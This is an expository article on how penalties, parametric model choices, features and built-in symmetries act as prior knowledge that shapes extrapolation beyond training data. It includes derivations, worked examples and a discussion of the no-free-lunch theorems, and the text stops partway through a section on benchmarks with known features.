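# Regularisation as prior knowledge: how penalties, parametric models and built-in structure affect extrapolation

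## What do regularisation, prior knowledge and extrapolation mean?

Regularisation is any addition to a fitting procedure that makes it prefer some solutions over others, independently of how well they fit the data. Statisticians and machine-learning engineers use it mostly to stop a flexible model from fitting the noise in a small sample. It also matters when a model has to predict in conditions that its training data never covered. There are no measurements there to determine the prediction, so the fitting procedure's preferences determine much of it.

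That suggests that a regulariser expresses an assumption about the world, and that a true assumption can improve predictions where there are no data. In *VERaiPHY*, an introduction to machine learning for physicists, Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) describe a closed formula as an "extremely regularized" representation that often extrapolates well. But a false assumption can make those predictions worse, and many everyday regularisers express very little about the world.

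### Fitting, penalties and bias

Supervised learning begins with pairs of inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, such as the floor area and age of a house together with its price. A model is a function $f_\theta(x)$ that depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters. The training loss measures how far the model's outputs miss the recorded ones, often as a sum of squared errors, and training means searching for the $\theta$ that makes the loss small. A penalty is an extra term in the loss that grows as the solution departs from what the analyst prefers:

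$$\sum_i \big(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda R(\theta).$$

Here $R$ is the penalty, and the penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much it counts against fit to the data.

In ridge regression the model is linear, with coefficients $\beta$, and $R$ is the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty pulls every coefficient toward zero, which is its shrinkage target. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the solution as $\hat\beta = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$, where each row of $X$ holds the inputs of one case. The added $\lambda I$ keeps the inverse stable when the inputs are so strongly correlated that $X^\top X$ has no usable inverse. This stability is a good reason to use ridge, and it doesn't depend on any prior knowledge about houses.

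A parametric model is a family of functions whose form is fixed in advance, except for a small number of unknown constants. A straight line and a power law $y = ax^b$ each have two such constants, and more data cannot change the form of either. A nonparametric model can become more flexible as the amount of data grows. For example, a method that predicts by averaging the most similar recorded cases can fit almost any curve if it has enough cases. A neural network has a fixed number of parameters, but usually so many that in practice it behaves more like a nonparametric model.

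No model of either sort learns from data alone. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that seen cases logically imply nothing about unseen ones, so some structural assumption has to connect them. This is called inductive bias, which means everything in a learning method, other than the data, that makes it choose one function over another. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). In these terms, regularisation is inductive bias that somebody has added to a fitting procedure.

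*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of ways to combine knowledge with data, defines knowledge as validated information about how things relate, and prior knowledge as knowledge that exists before the learning task and apart from its data. By this definition, a bias counts as prior knowledge only if the preference behind it has been validated. The mathematics of a penalty works equally well whether that preference came from established physics or a software default.

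### Interpolation, extrapolation and shift

With a single input, it is easy to tell interpolation from extrapolation. Someone who has measured how far a spring stretches under loads of 1 to 5 kilograms interpolates when predicting the stretch at 3 kilograms and extrapolates when predicting it at 20. The distinction is less clear with many inputs. A common definition uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Predicting at a new point counts as interpolation if the point is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

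Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that this definition is no guide to performance in high dimensions. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a theorem they cite implies that a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$, which is some 11 trillion at $d = 100$. They found much the same with real images. In 30 randomly chosen dimensions of a trained image network's internal representation, only about 1% of test pictures from ImageNet, a standard image collection, fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. By the hull definition, nearly everything a modern network does is extrapolation, including what it does very well.

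Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most test points do lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, the stage just before the output. He also found that accuracy was more closely related to closeness to the training data than to hull membership. The two papers disagree about whether test points lie inside the hull within a network, but on either account hull membership is of little use for predicting error. It is more useful to define extrapolation loosely, as prediction at inputs outside the region that the training data cover.

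Extrapolation concerns individual inputs, whereas distribution shift is a change in the whole population between training and use. Test cases are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) distinguish three kinds of shift in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, a study of regression models moved from one population to another. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes what each kind leaves unchanged, and the night-time example below comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). In the table, $p(x)$ is the distribution of inputs, $p(y)$ that of outputs, and $p(y \mid x)$ that of outputs for a given input.

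| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | A vision model trained on daytime images goes into use at night |
| Label | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | A diagnostic model moves to a clinic where more patients have the disease |
| Concept | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | The same exposure carries a different risk in another population |

Extrapolation is the most difficult form of covariate shift. A standard remedy for milder cases is to give more weight to the training cases that resemble the new population, but this only works if such cases exist. Concept shift is harder still because, as Langseth and colleagues note, no reweighting can recover a relationship that has changed. The only remaining option is then to use outside knowledge about which effects are stable.

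In practice, we rarely know which kind of distribution shift has occurred. Langseth and colleagues could not verify that American and European heart patients share the same $p(y \mid x)$, so they did not assume it. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) also reports criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too narrow for common tasks.

### Why a penalty is also a prior

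The claim that a penalty states a belief has an exact version. Take a linear model in which $y_i = x_i^\top \beta + \varepsilon_i$ and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed outputs given $\beta$, is then proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2\Big).$$

Suppose an analyst thinks, before seeing the data, that each coefficient is probably near zero, and expresses this as a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. This is a prior, a probability distribution over parameters or functions that represents what someone believes before seeing the data. The density of this Gaussian prior is proportional to $\exp(-\sum_j \beta_j^2 / 2\tau^2)$.

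By Bayes' theorem, the posterior distribution, which describes belief about $\beta$ after the data, is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Taking the logarithm, flipping the sign and multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives

$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\sum_j \beta_j^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The $\beta$ that minimises this expression is the most probable value under the posterior, and it equals the ridge estimate with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. The penalty strength is therefore the noise variance divided by the prior variance, which is also how *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) writes it. A large $\lambda$ is appropriate when the data are noisy or the analyst's prior beliefs are firm. As the prior gets wider, $\lambda$ falls toward zero and the estimate approaches ordinary least squares.

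A Laplace prior produces a different penalty. Its density, $\exp(-|\beta_j|/\kappa)/(2\kappa)$, has a sharp peak at zero and fatter tails than a Gaussian. The same steps turn it into the penalty $(2\sigma^2/\kappa)\sum_j |\beta_j|$, known as the L1 penalty or the lasso, which tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. Roughly, the Gaussian prior suits problems with many modest effects, while the Laplace prior suits problems where most effects are near zero and a few are large.

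This equivalence depends on using the peak of the posterior as the estimate. *Bayesian $l_0$-regularized Least Squares* (2017) shows that a penalised least-squares solution can also be the posterior mean under a different, implied prior. With a Gaussian prior, the peak and the mean coincide, so choosing between them doesn't change the estimate. With a Laplace prior, they differ. That prior gives zero probability to a coefficient being exactly zero, so the lasso's exact zeros come from using the peak rather than from a prior belief that some coefficients are exactly zero.

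Analysts usually pick $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which scores each trial value on data held out of the fit. The astronomy textbook also uses validation data to set the width of its prior. A "prior" tuned this way is partly a summary of the training population.

### What the target, the structure and the strength assert

Nothing obliges the target to be zero. Langseth and colleagues use the general Gaussian penalty, which (leaving aside a conventional factor of one half) is

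$$\lambda\,(\beta - \mu)^\top P\,(\beta - \mu).$$

With a squared-error loss, the penalty $\lambda(\beta-\mu)^\top P(\beta-\mu)$ corresponds to a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu$, the target, and covariance $(\sigma^2/\lambda)P^{-1}$. The solution is $\hat\beta = (X^\top X + \lambda P)^{-1}(X^\top y + \lambda P\mu)$, a weighted compromise between the least-squares estimate and $\mu$. Ridge sets $\mu$ to zero and $P$ to the identity matrix. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets by penalized estimation* (2020) describes fitting with a nonzero target as subtracting the target's predictions from $y$, then regressing the remainder on the inputs with an ordinary ridge penalty. The fitted coefficients are corrections to the target.

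The target $\mu$ is a claim about the coefficients, including their signs and sizes. Langseth and colleagues call ridge's zero target "a statement of ignorance, not of knowledge". That seems a fair account of why people use it, although "effects centre on zero" is still a claim and can be wrong. Langseth and colleagues also note that "shrinkage" is a misnomer when the target isn't zero. If $\mu$ lies further from zero than the unpenalised estimate does, the penalty pushes the coefficients outward.

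The matrix $P$ encodes which departures from the target would be surprising. If $P$ is the identity, the penalty for a departure of a given size is the same for every coefficient. A diagonal $P$ with entries $1/\sigma_j^2$, where $\sigma_j$ is now the analyst's uncertainty about coefficient $j$, keeps the well-understood coefficients close to their targets and lets the data determine the uncertain ones. A full matrix can also express that two coefficients should move together, even when nobody knows the value of either.

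In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) fits a polynomial $\sum_j w_j x^j$ with the penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $\gamma > 1$, so each higher power is penalised more heavily than the one before. This penalty has the same form, with a zero target and $P = \text{diag}(1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots)$. It expresses the belief that the world is probably simple and that the higher powers need strong evidence.

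The remaining parameter, $\lambda$, sets how much weight the prior beliefs get relative to the data. Langseth and colleagues take $\mu$ and $P$ from outside the data but choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, because people judge directions and relative sizes more reliably than absolute magnitudes. If the prior is useless, cross-validation can reduce its influence by shrinking $\lambda$ towards zero. They acknowledge that the held-out data also come from the training population, so cross-validation measures how useful the prior is for that population, not for the one where the model will be used.

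### A worked example with one slope

Suppose someone takes ten measurements, two at each of $x = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8$ and $1.0$, and wants a prediction at $x = 3$. The model is a line through the origin, $y = \beta x$. The sum of the squared inputs is $S = 4.4$, and the least-squares slope comes out at 1.5. Adding the penalty $\lambda(\beta - \mu)^2$ to the squared error and setting the derivative to zero gives

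$$\hat\beta = \frac{1.5\,S + \lambda\mu}{S + \lambda}.$$

Let $\lambda = 2S = 8.8$, so that the target gets twice the weight of the data and $\hat\beta = (1.5 + 2\mu)/3$. Suppose also that the true value at $x = 3$ is 3.0, which corresponds to a slope of 1. The ten measurements may have been noisy, or the relationship may flatten out beyond $x = 1$, but the predictions are the same either way.

| Target $\mu$ | Fitted slope | Prediction at $x = 3$ | Error |
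|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.50 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| −1 | −0.17 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

The last three rows use the same data and penalty strength, so whether the penalty helps or harms depends on the value it pulls toward. Pulling toward 1 removes two thirds of the error, pulling toward −1 more than doubles it, and pulling toward zero replaces an overestimate with an underestimate of the same size.

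*Elliptical Insights* (2013) recounts the statistician Donald Marquardt's reading of ridge regression, in which the penalty acts like a set of fictitious observations, all with $y = 0$, added to the real ones. The same reading works for a penalty that pulls the slope toward any target $\mu$. Here $\lambda(\beta - \mu)^2$ equals the squared error from one fictitious observation at $x = \sqrt{8.8} \approx 2.97$, with $y = 2.97\mu$. The analyst has in effect added a data point almost exactly where the prediction is wanted, and if that point is close to the truth, it pulls the fitted line toward the truth.

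Langseth and colleagues show that the penalty reduces bias in the new population only if the target is closer to the truth there than the unpenalised estimate is. In the example, that means a target between 0.5 and 1.5. This rule is exact when $\lambda$ is very large, because the estimate then matches the target, but it is a little too strict for weaker penalties. At $\lambda = 2S$, any target between 0 and 1.5 gives less bias than least squares. The ideal target is 0.75, which is far enough below the truth to cancel the pull of the data. Even a target of zero would give a slope of exactly 1 at $\lambda = S/2$, but only by luck. If the slope at $x = 3$ had been 2, shrinking toward zero would have increased the bias at every strength.

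### Other places where knowledge can enter

A penalty on coefficients is only one way to build an assumption into a model. Von Rueden and colleagues classify these ways by where the assumption enters: the training data, the set of functions the model can represent, the learning algorithm (including the loss), or the finished model, where an analyst can discard predictions that break a known constraint.

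A penalty in the loss can act on the model's outputs instead of its parameters. In one of their examples, deeper water in a lake must be at least as dense as the water above it, and the loss can penalise every violation. Computing this penalty requires only inputs and the model's own outputs, not measured densities, so in principle an analyst can apply it at depths nobody has sampled. Their general formula lists such a knowledge-based term separately from the ordinary regulariser, whereas the thesis treats the two as the same kind of thing, differing in how much information they contain. This is a disagreement about what "regularisation" should cover.

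The choice of features, meaning the form in which the model receives its inputs, can matter even more. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a neural network on $\sin(x)$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. With plain $x$ as input, its average error in the test region was 156% of the average size of the true values. An identical network given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs fitted the training data equally well, but its test error was 0.3%.

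The new features place every $x$ on the same circle, so the test points land among the training points and extrapolation becomes interpolation. Using these features also assumes that the true function is periodic. A degree-nine polynomial matches the sine curve to within about 1% over the training range, yet the second network's predictions were off by nearly 100% when compared with that polynomial. This experiment had no noise, so the two curves could in principle be distinguished using the training data. If measurement noise were much larger than the small gap between them, no test on the training range could distinguish them reliably.

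Choosing a model family can impose a hard constraint. Fitting a straight line, for example, excludes every curve, whereas a penalty is a soft preference that enough data can outweigh. A neural network's architecture, its fixed wiring, can also impose hard constraints. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it appears. Wilson argues that hard constraints of this kind are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. As a simple alternative, he suggests taking an unconstrained network and penalising its distance from a convolutional one.

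The mildest option is data augmentation, which changes the data and leaves the model as it is. It adds transformed copies of the training examples, such as rotated pictures with their labels unchanged, so that the model learns the invariance from them. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, report that models with no built-in rotational symmetry can learn to respect it with high accuracy this way, though not exactly.

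*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a review of machine learning in fundamental physics, compares building a symmetry into a model's architecture with teaching it through data augmentation. A built-in symmetry holds for any input and takes less data to learn. Augmentation is easier to implement and more adaptable, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will respect the symmetry. However, a model that enforces a symmetry perfectly can never discover new physics that violates it.

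## Why can the training data not settle how a model should extrapolate?

Penalties, features and built-in symmetries all make a model prefer one continuation of the data over another. Aguilar and colleagues argue that an analyst cannot reliably avoid choosing between continuations by collecting more data in the range already covered and keeping whichever model predicts it best. For any finite training range, infinitely many processes agree there to within any chosen tolerance and differ by any amount beyond it.

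Functions that agree at every training input can still differ outside the range of the data. For example, take any function $f$ and add the term $r\max(0, x - b)$, which is zero up to the edge of the data at $b$ and has slope $r$ beyond it. The new function matches $f$ at every training input, whatever the value of $r$, so measurements inside the range provide no information about $r$.

A reader could reasonably dismiss that function as contrived, because it has a kink exactly where the data stop. The sine and its degree-nine Taylor polynomial, from the experiment described earlier, are harder to dismiss because both are smooth and have short formulas. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, their root-mean-square gap is 0.0016, about 0.2% of the sine's root-mean-square value. At $3\pi$, where the sine is zero, the polynomial is about 796.

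The formal term for this situation is observational equivalence. Two processes $P_1$ and $P_2$ are $\varepsilon$-observationally equivalent on a training window $W$ if

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(P_1(x) - P_2(x))^2\big]} \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average is over the distribution of training inputs in $W$. The definition puts no restriction on what either process does outside the window.

### How often any test can pick the right process

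Suppose an analyst has $n$ measurements from the window, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The analyst knows that the truth is either $P_1$ or $P_2$ and has the exact formula for both. A test is any rule that takes the measurements and names one of the two. A rule that always names the sine is right every time when the truth is the sine and never otherwise, so the useful figure is a test's success rate for whichever candidate it handles worse. Proposition 1 of the paper gives an upper limit on this rate:

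$$\min_{k \in \{1,2\}} \Pr(\text{test names } P_k \mid P_k \text{ is true}) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It equals one half at $z = 0$ and approaches 1 as $z$ grows.

The proof has three steps. First, the lower of two success rates cannot exceed their average, so it is enough to limit the average.

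Second, with the inputs fixed, each candidate predicts $n$ outputs, which form a single point in $n$-dimensional space. The measurements scatter around the true point with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The squared distance between the two candidates' points is $S^2 = \sum_i (P_1(x_i) - P_2(x_i))^2$, and the best possible test is to choose the point nearer to the measurements. This test fails only when the noise in the direction from the true point to the other exceeds $S/2$, so its success rate is $\Phi(S/2\sigma)$.

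Third, the inputs are random, and the average of $S^2$ over them is at most $n\varepsilon^2$. Because $\Phi(\sqrt{v}/2\sigma)$ rises more and more slowly as $v$ increases, the success rate averaged over the inputs is at most the value of this function at $v = n\varepsilon^2$, which is the limit.

The limit for the sine and its polynomial, with $\varepsilon = 0.0016$ and noise of 0.1 (about a seventh of the sine's typical size), is as follows.

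| Measurements $n$ | $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon/2\sigma$ | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 79% |
| 100,000 | 2.53 | 99.4% |

With a hundred measurements, the best possible test is barely more accurate than a coin toss. Reducing the noise to 0.01 has the same effect as taking a hundred times as many measurements, because only the ratio $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon/\sigma$ matters. Aguilar and colleagues give a case with a larger gap, where $\varepsilon = 0.071$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $n = 200$, and a test can be right at most 84% of the time.

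The limit weakens as $n$ grows. In the sine example, a 95% success rate becomes possible at roughly 42,000 measurements, and well beyond that number the proposition rules out almost nothing. It therefore concerns limited, noisy data, except when the two functions agree exactly on the window, as $f$ and $f + r\max(0, x-b)$ do. In that case $\varepsilon$ is zero and the limit stays at 50% for any $n$.

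The proposition also covers cross-validation, which scores models on data held out from the same $n$ measurements in the same window. A separate validation set doesn't help if its inputs also come from the window, since its points count toward $n$. *Predicting is not Understanding*, a paper on image models, likewise concludes that performance within the training domain cannot guide the choice of a model for use outside it without further assumptions.

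A penalty acts as a prior, and here the prior decides between the sine and the polynomial. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the sine after seeing the data equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the measurements are under the sine than under the polynomial. With 100 measurements and noise of 0.1, this ratio typically moves the odds by only about 16%, and in the wrong direction almost as often as in the right one. Someone who starts at nine to one for or against a periodic process will therefore finish close to where they started. A penalty that is larger for one candidate than for the other will settle the choice, but the data in the window provide little evidence of whether that choice is correct.

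### Experiments with two matched curves

In the sine experiment, only the network with sine and cosine features extrapolated well, although the network with plain $x$ as input had the same average error inside the window, 0.3%. Aguilar and colleagues also trained the plain network on points from the Taylor polynomial. Its error outside the window was then 154.3% against the sine and 100.5% against the polynomial, almost the same as the 155.9% and 100.6% after training on the sine. Outside the window, its output continued as a smooth curve that eventually levelled off, matching neither the sine nor the polynomial. This architecture tends to extrapolate that way whatever curve it has fitted.

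*From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) reports a similar pattern for one-dimensional networks trained on regions of three different sizes. At all three sizes, the networks tended to agree inside the training region but extrapolate differently.

The second matched pair in Aguilar and colleagues is a power law, $x^2$, and an exponential, $4^{x-1}$. The two curves are equal at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, and between those points they differ by about 7.5% of the typical size of $x^2$. The training data were 150 noisy points between 1 and 2, and the test range ran from 2 to 10. At $x = 10$ the power law is 100 and the exponential is 262,144.

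A straight-line fit can express either curve, because $y$ is a power law in $x$ when $\log y$ is linear in $\log x$, and an exponential when $\log y$ is linear in $x$. The table gives the ordinary least squares results for both curves and both sources of data.

| Source of data | Logarithm taken of | Error inside window | Error outside, against $x^2$ | Error outside, against $4^{x-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
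| $x^2$ | input and output | 1.0% | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| $x^2$ | output only | 3.2% | over 9,999% | 13.5% |
| $4^{x-1}$ | output only | 1.1% | over 9,999% | 12.8% |
| $4^{x-1}$ | input and output | 3.1% | 5.6% | 99.8% |

Outside the window, the result depended almost entirely on the choice of scale. The fit with two logarithms produced a curve close to $x^2$ even when all the data came from the exponential, and the fit with one logarithm produced a curve close to the exponential even when all the data came from $x^2$. This is perhaps the paper's clearest evidence that the analyst's assumption can matter more than the data.

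Here, though, the data did favour the correct scale, which had about a third of the error inside the window, so a careful analyst could have picked it. This is consistent with the proposition, whose limit on a test's success rate is practically 100% for these values of $n$, $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their proposition imposes no real restriction on either matched pair. The experiments show how much depends on the assumption, but they do not test the theorem.

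The paper calls the whole assumption a "commitment", made up of the input features, any transformation of the output, and the model class. These have to fit together. A neural network trained on the logarithms of both input and output, the correct scale for $x^2$, still had an error of 83.3% outside the training window, compared with 3.2% for the straight line. The network could represent a straight line on that scale, but nothing in its training made it continue as one.

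### Pretrained models

A large pretrained model might have learned how such curves usually continue. Aguilar and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFN and TimesFM, with their weights frozen. TabPFN takes a small table of examples as input and predicts the missing entries, and TimesFM forecasts the next values of a time series.

On the sine task, TabPFN's error outside the window was 226.2% with plain $x$ and 0.1% when the table contained columns for $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. TimesFM's errors were 8.9% and 1.0%. The low error on the plain series suggests that TimesFM was already biased towards periodic continuations. When its input came from the Taylor polynomial, it still forecast something like a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial that had produced the data. Pretraining had apparently supplied prior knowledge that suited the sine but not the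 polynomial.

The power law was harder for both models. TabPFN does not extrapolate beyond the range of its examples, and it succeeded on the sine only because the two new columns brought the test points back into that range. Taking logarithms brings the test points closer to the training range but still leaves them outside it, since the training values of $\log x$ run from 0 to 0.69 and the test values from 0.69 to 2.30. Even with the correct scale, TabPFN's error was 85.4%, no better than without it. TimesFM's error fell to 28.3%, still much higher than that of the straight-line fit.

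### Four tests from the natural sciences

The matched curves are artificial, but Aguilar and colleagues also studied four problems from the natural sciences. The two simplest have known equations. In the first, a simulated chemical system, the concentration $x_i$ changes at the rate $F - Bx_i - Rx_ix_j$, where $F$, $B$ and $R$ are constants. Given the terms $x_i$ and $x_ix_j$ as features, least squares recovered the constants and had no error outside the training range. A neural network had an error of 16.9% with the same features and 24.4% with the raw concentrations.

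The second used a NASA catalogue of planets around other stars. By Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital period is proportional to $a^{1.5}M^{-0.5}$, where $a$ is the size of its orbit and $M$ is the mass of its star. The models were trained on 1,881 planets with orbits smaller than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun and tested on 481 planets farther out.

| Model | Inputs | Error on nearer planets | Error on farther planets |
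|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | $\log a$, $\log M$ | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Neural network | $\log a$, $\log M$ | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Neural network | $a$, $M$ | 6.9% | 79.0% |

The first two rows are almost identical on the nearer planets, so this example illustrates the main argument well with real data. Least squares estimated the exponents at 1.493 and −0.493, very close to the theoretical values. Taking logarithms did little to improve the network without the added assumption of linearity.

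The third test was to recognise stretches of DNA that code for proteins. A small sequence model was trained on yeast and tested on five other organisms. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one, so 0.5 is chance. Two standard versions of the model scored 0.459 and 0.445 on the tuberculosis bacterium, whose DNA has a very different chemical composition from yeast's. A version with features from the genetic code, such as its three-letter rhythm and the rarity of "stop" signals inside genes, scored 0.750 there and between 0.839 and 0.960 on the other four. These features also raised the score on yeast, from 0.745 or 0.776 to 0.962, so some of the gain must come from a better model overall rather than from a better choice between models that fit equally well.

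In the last test, an image network learned to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and was then tested on slides from a fourth, which stains its tissue differently. On the same kind of score, it reached 0.998 on the familiar hospitals and 0.754 on the new one. Re-rendering every slide in a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised the score on the new hospital to 0.984. Standardising the colour channels of each image, which requires no physics, raised it to 0.987. The generic correction captured the relevant knowledge as well as the physical model did, namely that overall colour varies between hospitals and is of little use for detecting tumours.

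### Positions in a sequence

Sequence models, such as the transformers behind chatbots, usually receive a positional encoding, which is a set of numbers marking each item's place in the sequence. Aguilar and colleagues built a task in which the correct label depends only on position and repeats with a fixed period $P$. They trained a transformer and two alternative architectures, Mamba and S4D, on sequences four periods long, then had them label the next two periods. Random guessing would be wrong 99.6% of the time.

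An encoding made from the sine and cosine of $2\pi t/P$, where $t$ is the position, gave an error of at most 0.2% for every architecture and period $P$. The standard sinusoidal encoding, whose fixed frequencies are unrelated to $P$, gave an error of 98% or more.

The first of these results is not very surprising, because the encoding already contains the period. The encodings with adjustable frequencies are more informative, because they could in principle have learned the right frequency during training. With four learnable frequencies, every model fitted the training positions perfectly, yet average errors beyond them ranged from 7% to almost 100%. So it is not enough for a model family to contain the right answer, since training may produce another member that fits the data equally well.

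The architecture itself can occasionally supply the periodicity. In one robustness check, an S4D model with no positional encoding made no errors at a period of 512 when its internal memory was small, but failed when the memory was larger.

### How this differs from the no-free-lunch theorems

The general claim that learning needs assumptions is much older. In 1980, Mitchell considered a learner without any bias, which keeps every rule consistent with its examples. For any case it has not seen, half of the remaining rules give one answer and half give the other, so the learner can only look up the cases it has stored.

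Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared algorithms by their error only on inputs missing from the training set. Every algorithm has the same average error when all possible target functions are weighted equally. Cross-validation therefore does no better on average than "anti-cross-validation", which deliberately picks the candidate with the largest cross-validation error. These results became known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

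*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the previous days turned out. There are eight possible histories. Any prediction rule makes no mistakes in one of them, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last, so its average error across all eight is exactly one half.

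The usual objection to averaging evenly over all possible continuations is that it assumes the past carries no information about the future, which makes learning impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under this assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is just as likely as a blue one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds evidence that the real world is different. Data drawn evenly from all possibilities almost never have a description much shorter than the data themselves, whereas real datasets compress very well, and neural networks tend to prefer functions with short descriptions.

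Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the even average is a mathematical tool, not a description of the world. On his account, the theorems establish that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. Showing that real problems are not evenly distributed does not reveal which algorithm suits them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald still think he needs to justify using the even average, and they defend a weaker statement that does not rely on it: for any rule that works from data alone, there is a situation where it fails and some other rule succeeds. They add that many standard methods use a model supplied by the user as well as data, and that it makes sense to judge these methods relative to that model.

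The abstract of Wolpert's working-paper version notes that the equality holds when errors are counted as simply right or wrong, but that under squared error some algorithms have an advantage from the start. For example, if an outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1, always predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while guessing either 0 or 1 gives 0.5. Shrinking predictions toward the middle can therefore reduce squared error even where there is nothing to learn, and this benefit does not depend on knowledge of the particular problem.

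Aguilar and colleagues distinguish their result from these theorems in an appendix. No-free-lunch arguments need a very large set of possible targets, and they fail under ordinary assumptions such as smoothness, which link unseen inputs to seen ones. Proposition 1 needs only two candidate targets, and both can be smooth and simple, so assuming smoothness does not rule out either one. The limit in Proposition 1 also weakens as data accumulate, whereas the no-free-lunch average is the same for any amount of data.

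Assuming periodicity would exclude the Taylor polynomial at once. Although periodicity could be called a kind of regularity, the paper argues that assuming it is a specific claim about the process rather than a general restriction on complexity, and the data in the window could not supply that claim. The prior knowledge in a regulariser may be only a generic preference for smooth or simple functions. Such a preference can be enough for predicting within the training range, but it helps to choose between two continuations only if it favours one of them.

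### Data from just beyond the window

The most direct way to break a tie is to measure where the candidates disagree. Aguilar and colleagues work out how far outside the window this has to be. Suppose that beyond the edge, the gap between two candidates grows at a rate of at least $r$, so that at a distance $u$ it is at least $ru$. Over a strip of width $\delta$, the mean squared gap is then at least

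$$\frac{1}{\delta}\int_0^\delta r^2u^2\,du = \frac{r^2\delta^2}{3},$$

and its square root is at least $r\delta/\sqrt{3}$. Once $\delta$ reaches $\sqrt{3}\,\varepsilon/r$, the typical gap in the strip is at least $\varepsilon$, as large as anything the definition allows inside the window. This is Corollary 3 of the paper.

A gap of that size may still be too small to detect. By Proposition 2, the best test on $n_V$ measurements in the strip succeeds with probability $\Phi(t_V/2)$, where $t_V$ is $\sqrt{n_V}$ times the typical gap there, divided by $\sigma$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $r = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the minimum width is 0.017. A hundred measurements in a strip that narrow give a success rate of at least 69%, which is also the upper limit for a hundred measurements inside the window. Widening the strip to 0.1 raises the lower bound to 99.8%.

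The paper tests the idea by selecting among four sets of features for a noisy sine wave, using 200 training points between $-\pi$ and 0. Cross-validation on the training data selected the sine and cosine features in 81.3% of 300 trials, and polynomials of degree seven or nine in the other 56. Scoring the same candidates on 100 extra points between 0 and $\pi$ led to the sine and cosine features being selected every time.

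That comparison favours the second method, which had additional data from a strip as wide as the training window. With a strip only 0.02 wide, close to the theoretical minimum, it selected correctly 57% to 69% of the time, worse than cross-validation. It began to outperform cross-validation at a width of 0.16, about 5% of the training window, and at 0.64 it selected correctly in about 99% of trials.

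This advice is useful to an analyst who can collect a few measurements slightly outside the usual range. The underlying problem remains, because the new measurements only widen the observed range, and the data still cannot distinguish between candidates that agree throughout it and diverge beyond it. The method also only ranks the candidates it is given, so the analyst must already have thought of the right one.

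### When the right features are not enough

The network that failed on the farther planets had the correct inputs, so good features are not enough. Aguilar and colleagues examine this with a benchmark whose inputs are $d$ angles and whose correct features, the sine and cosine of each angle, are known exactly. Every test point is a full turn away from the training range, so its sines and cosines fall among those of the training points.

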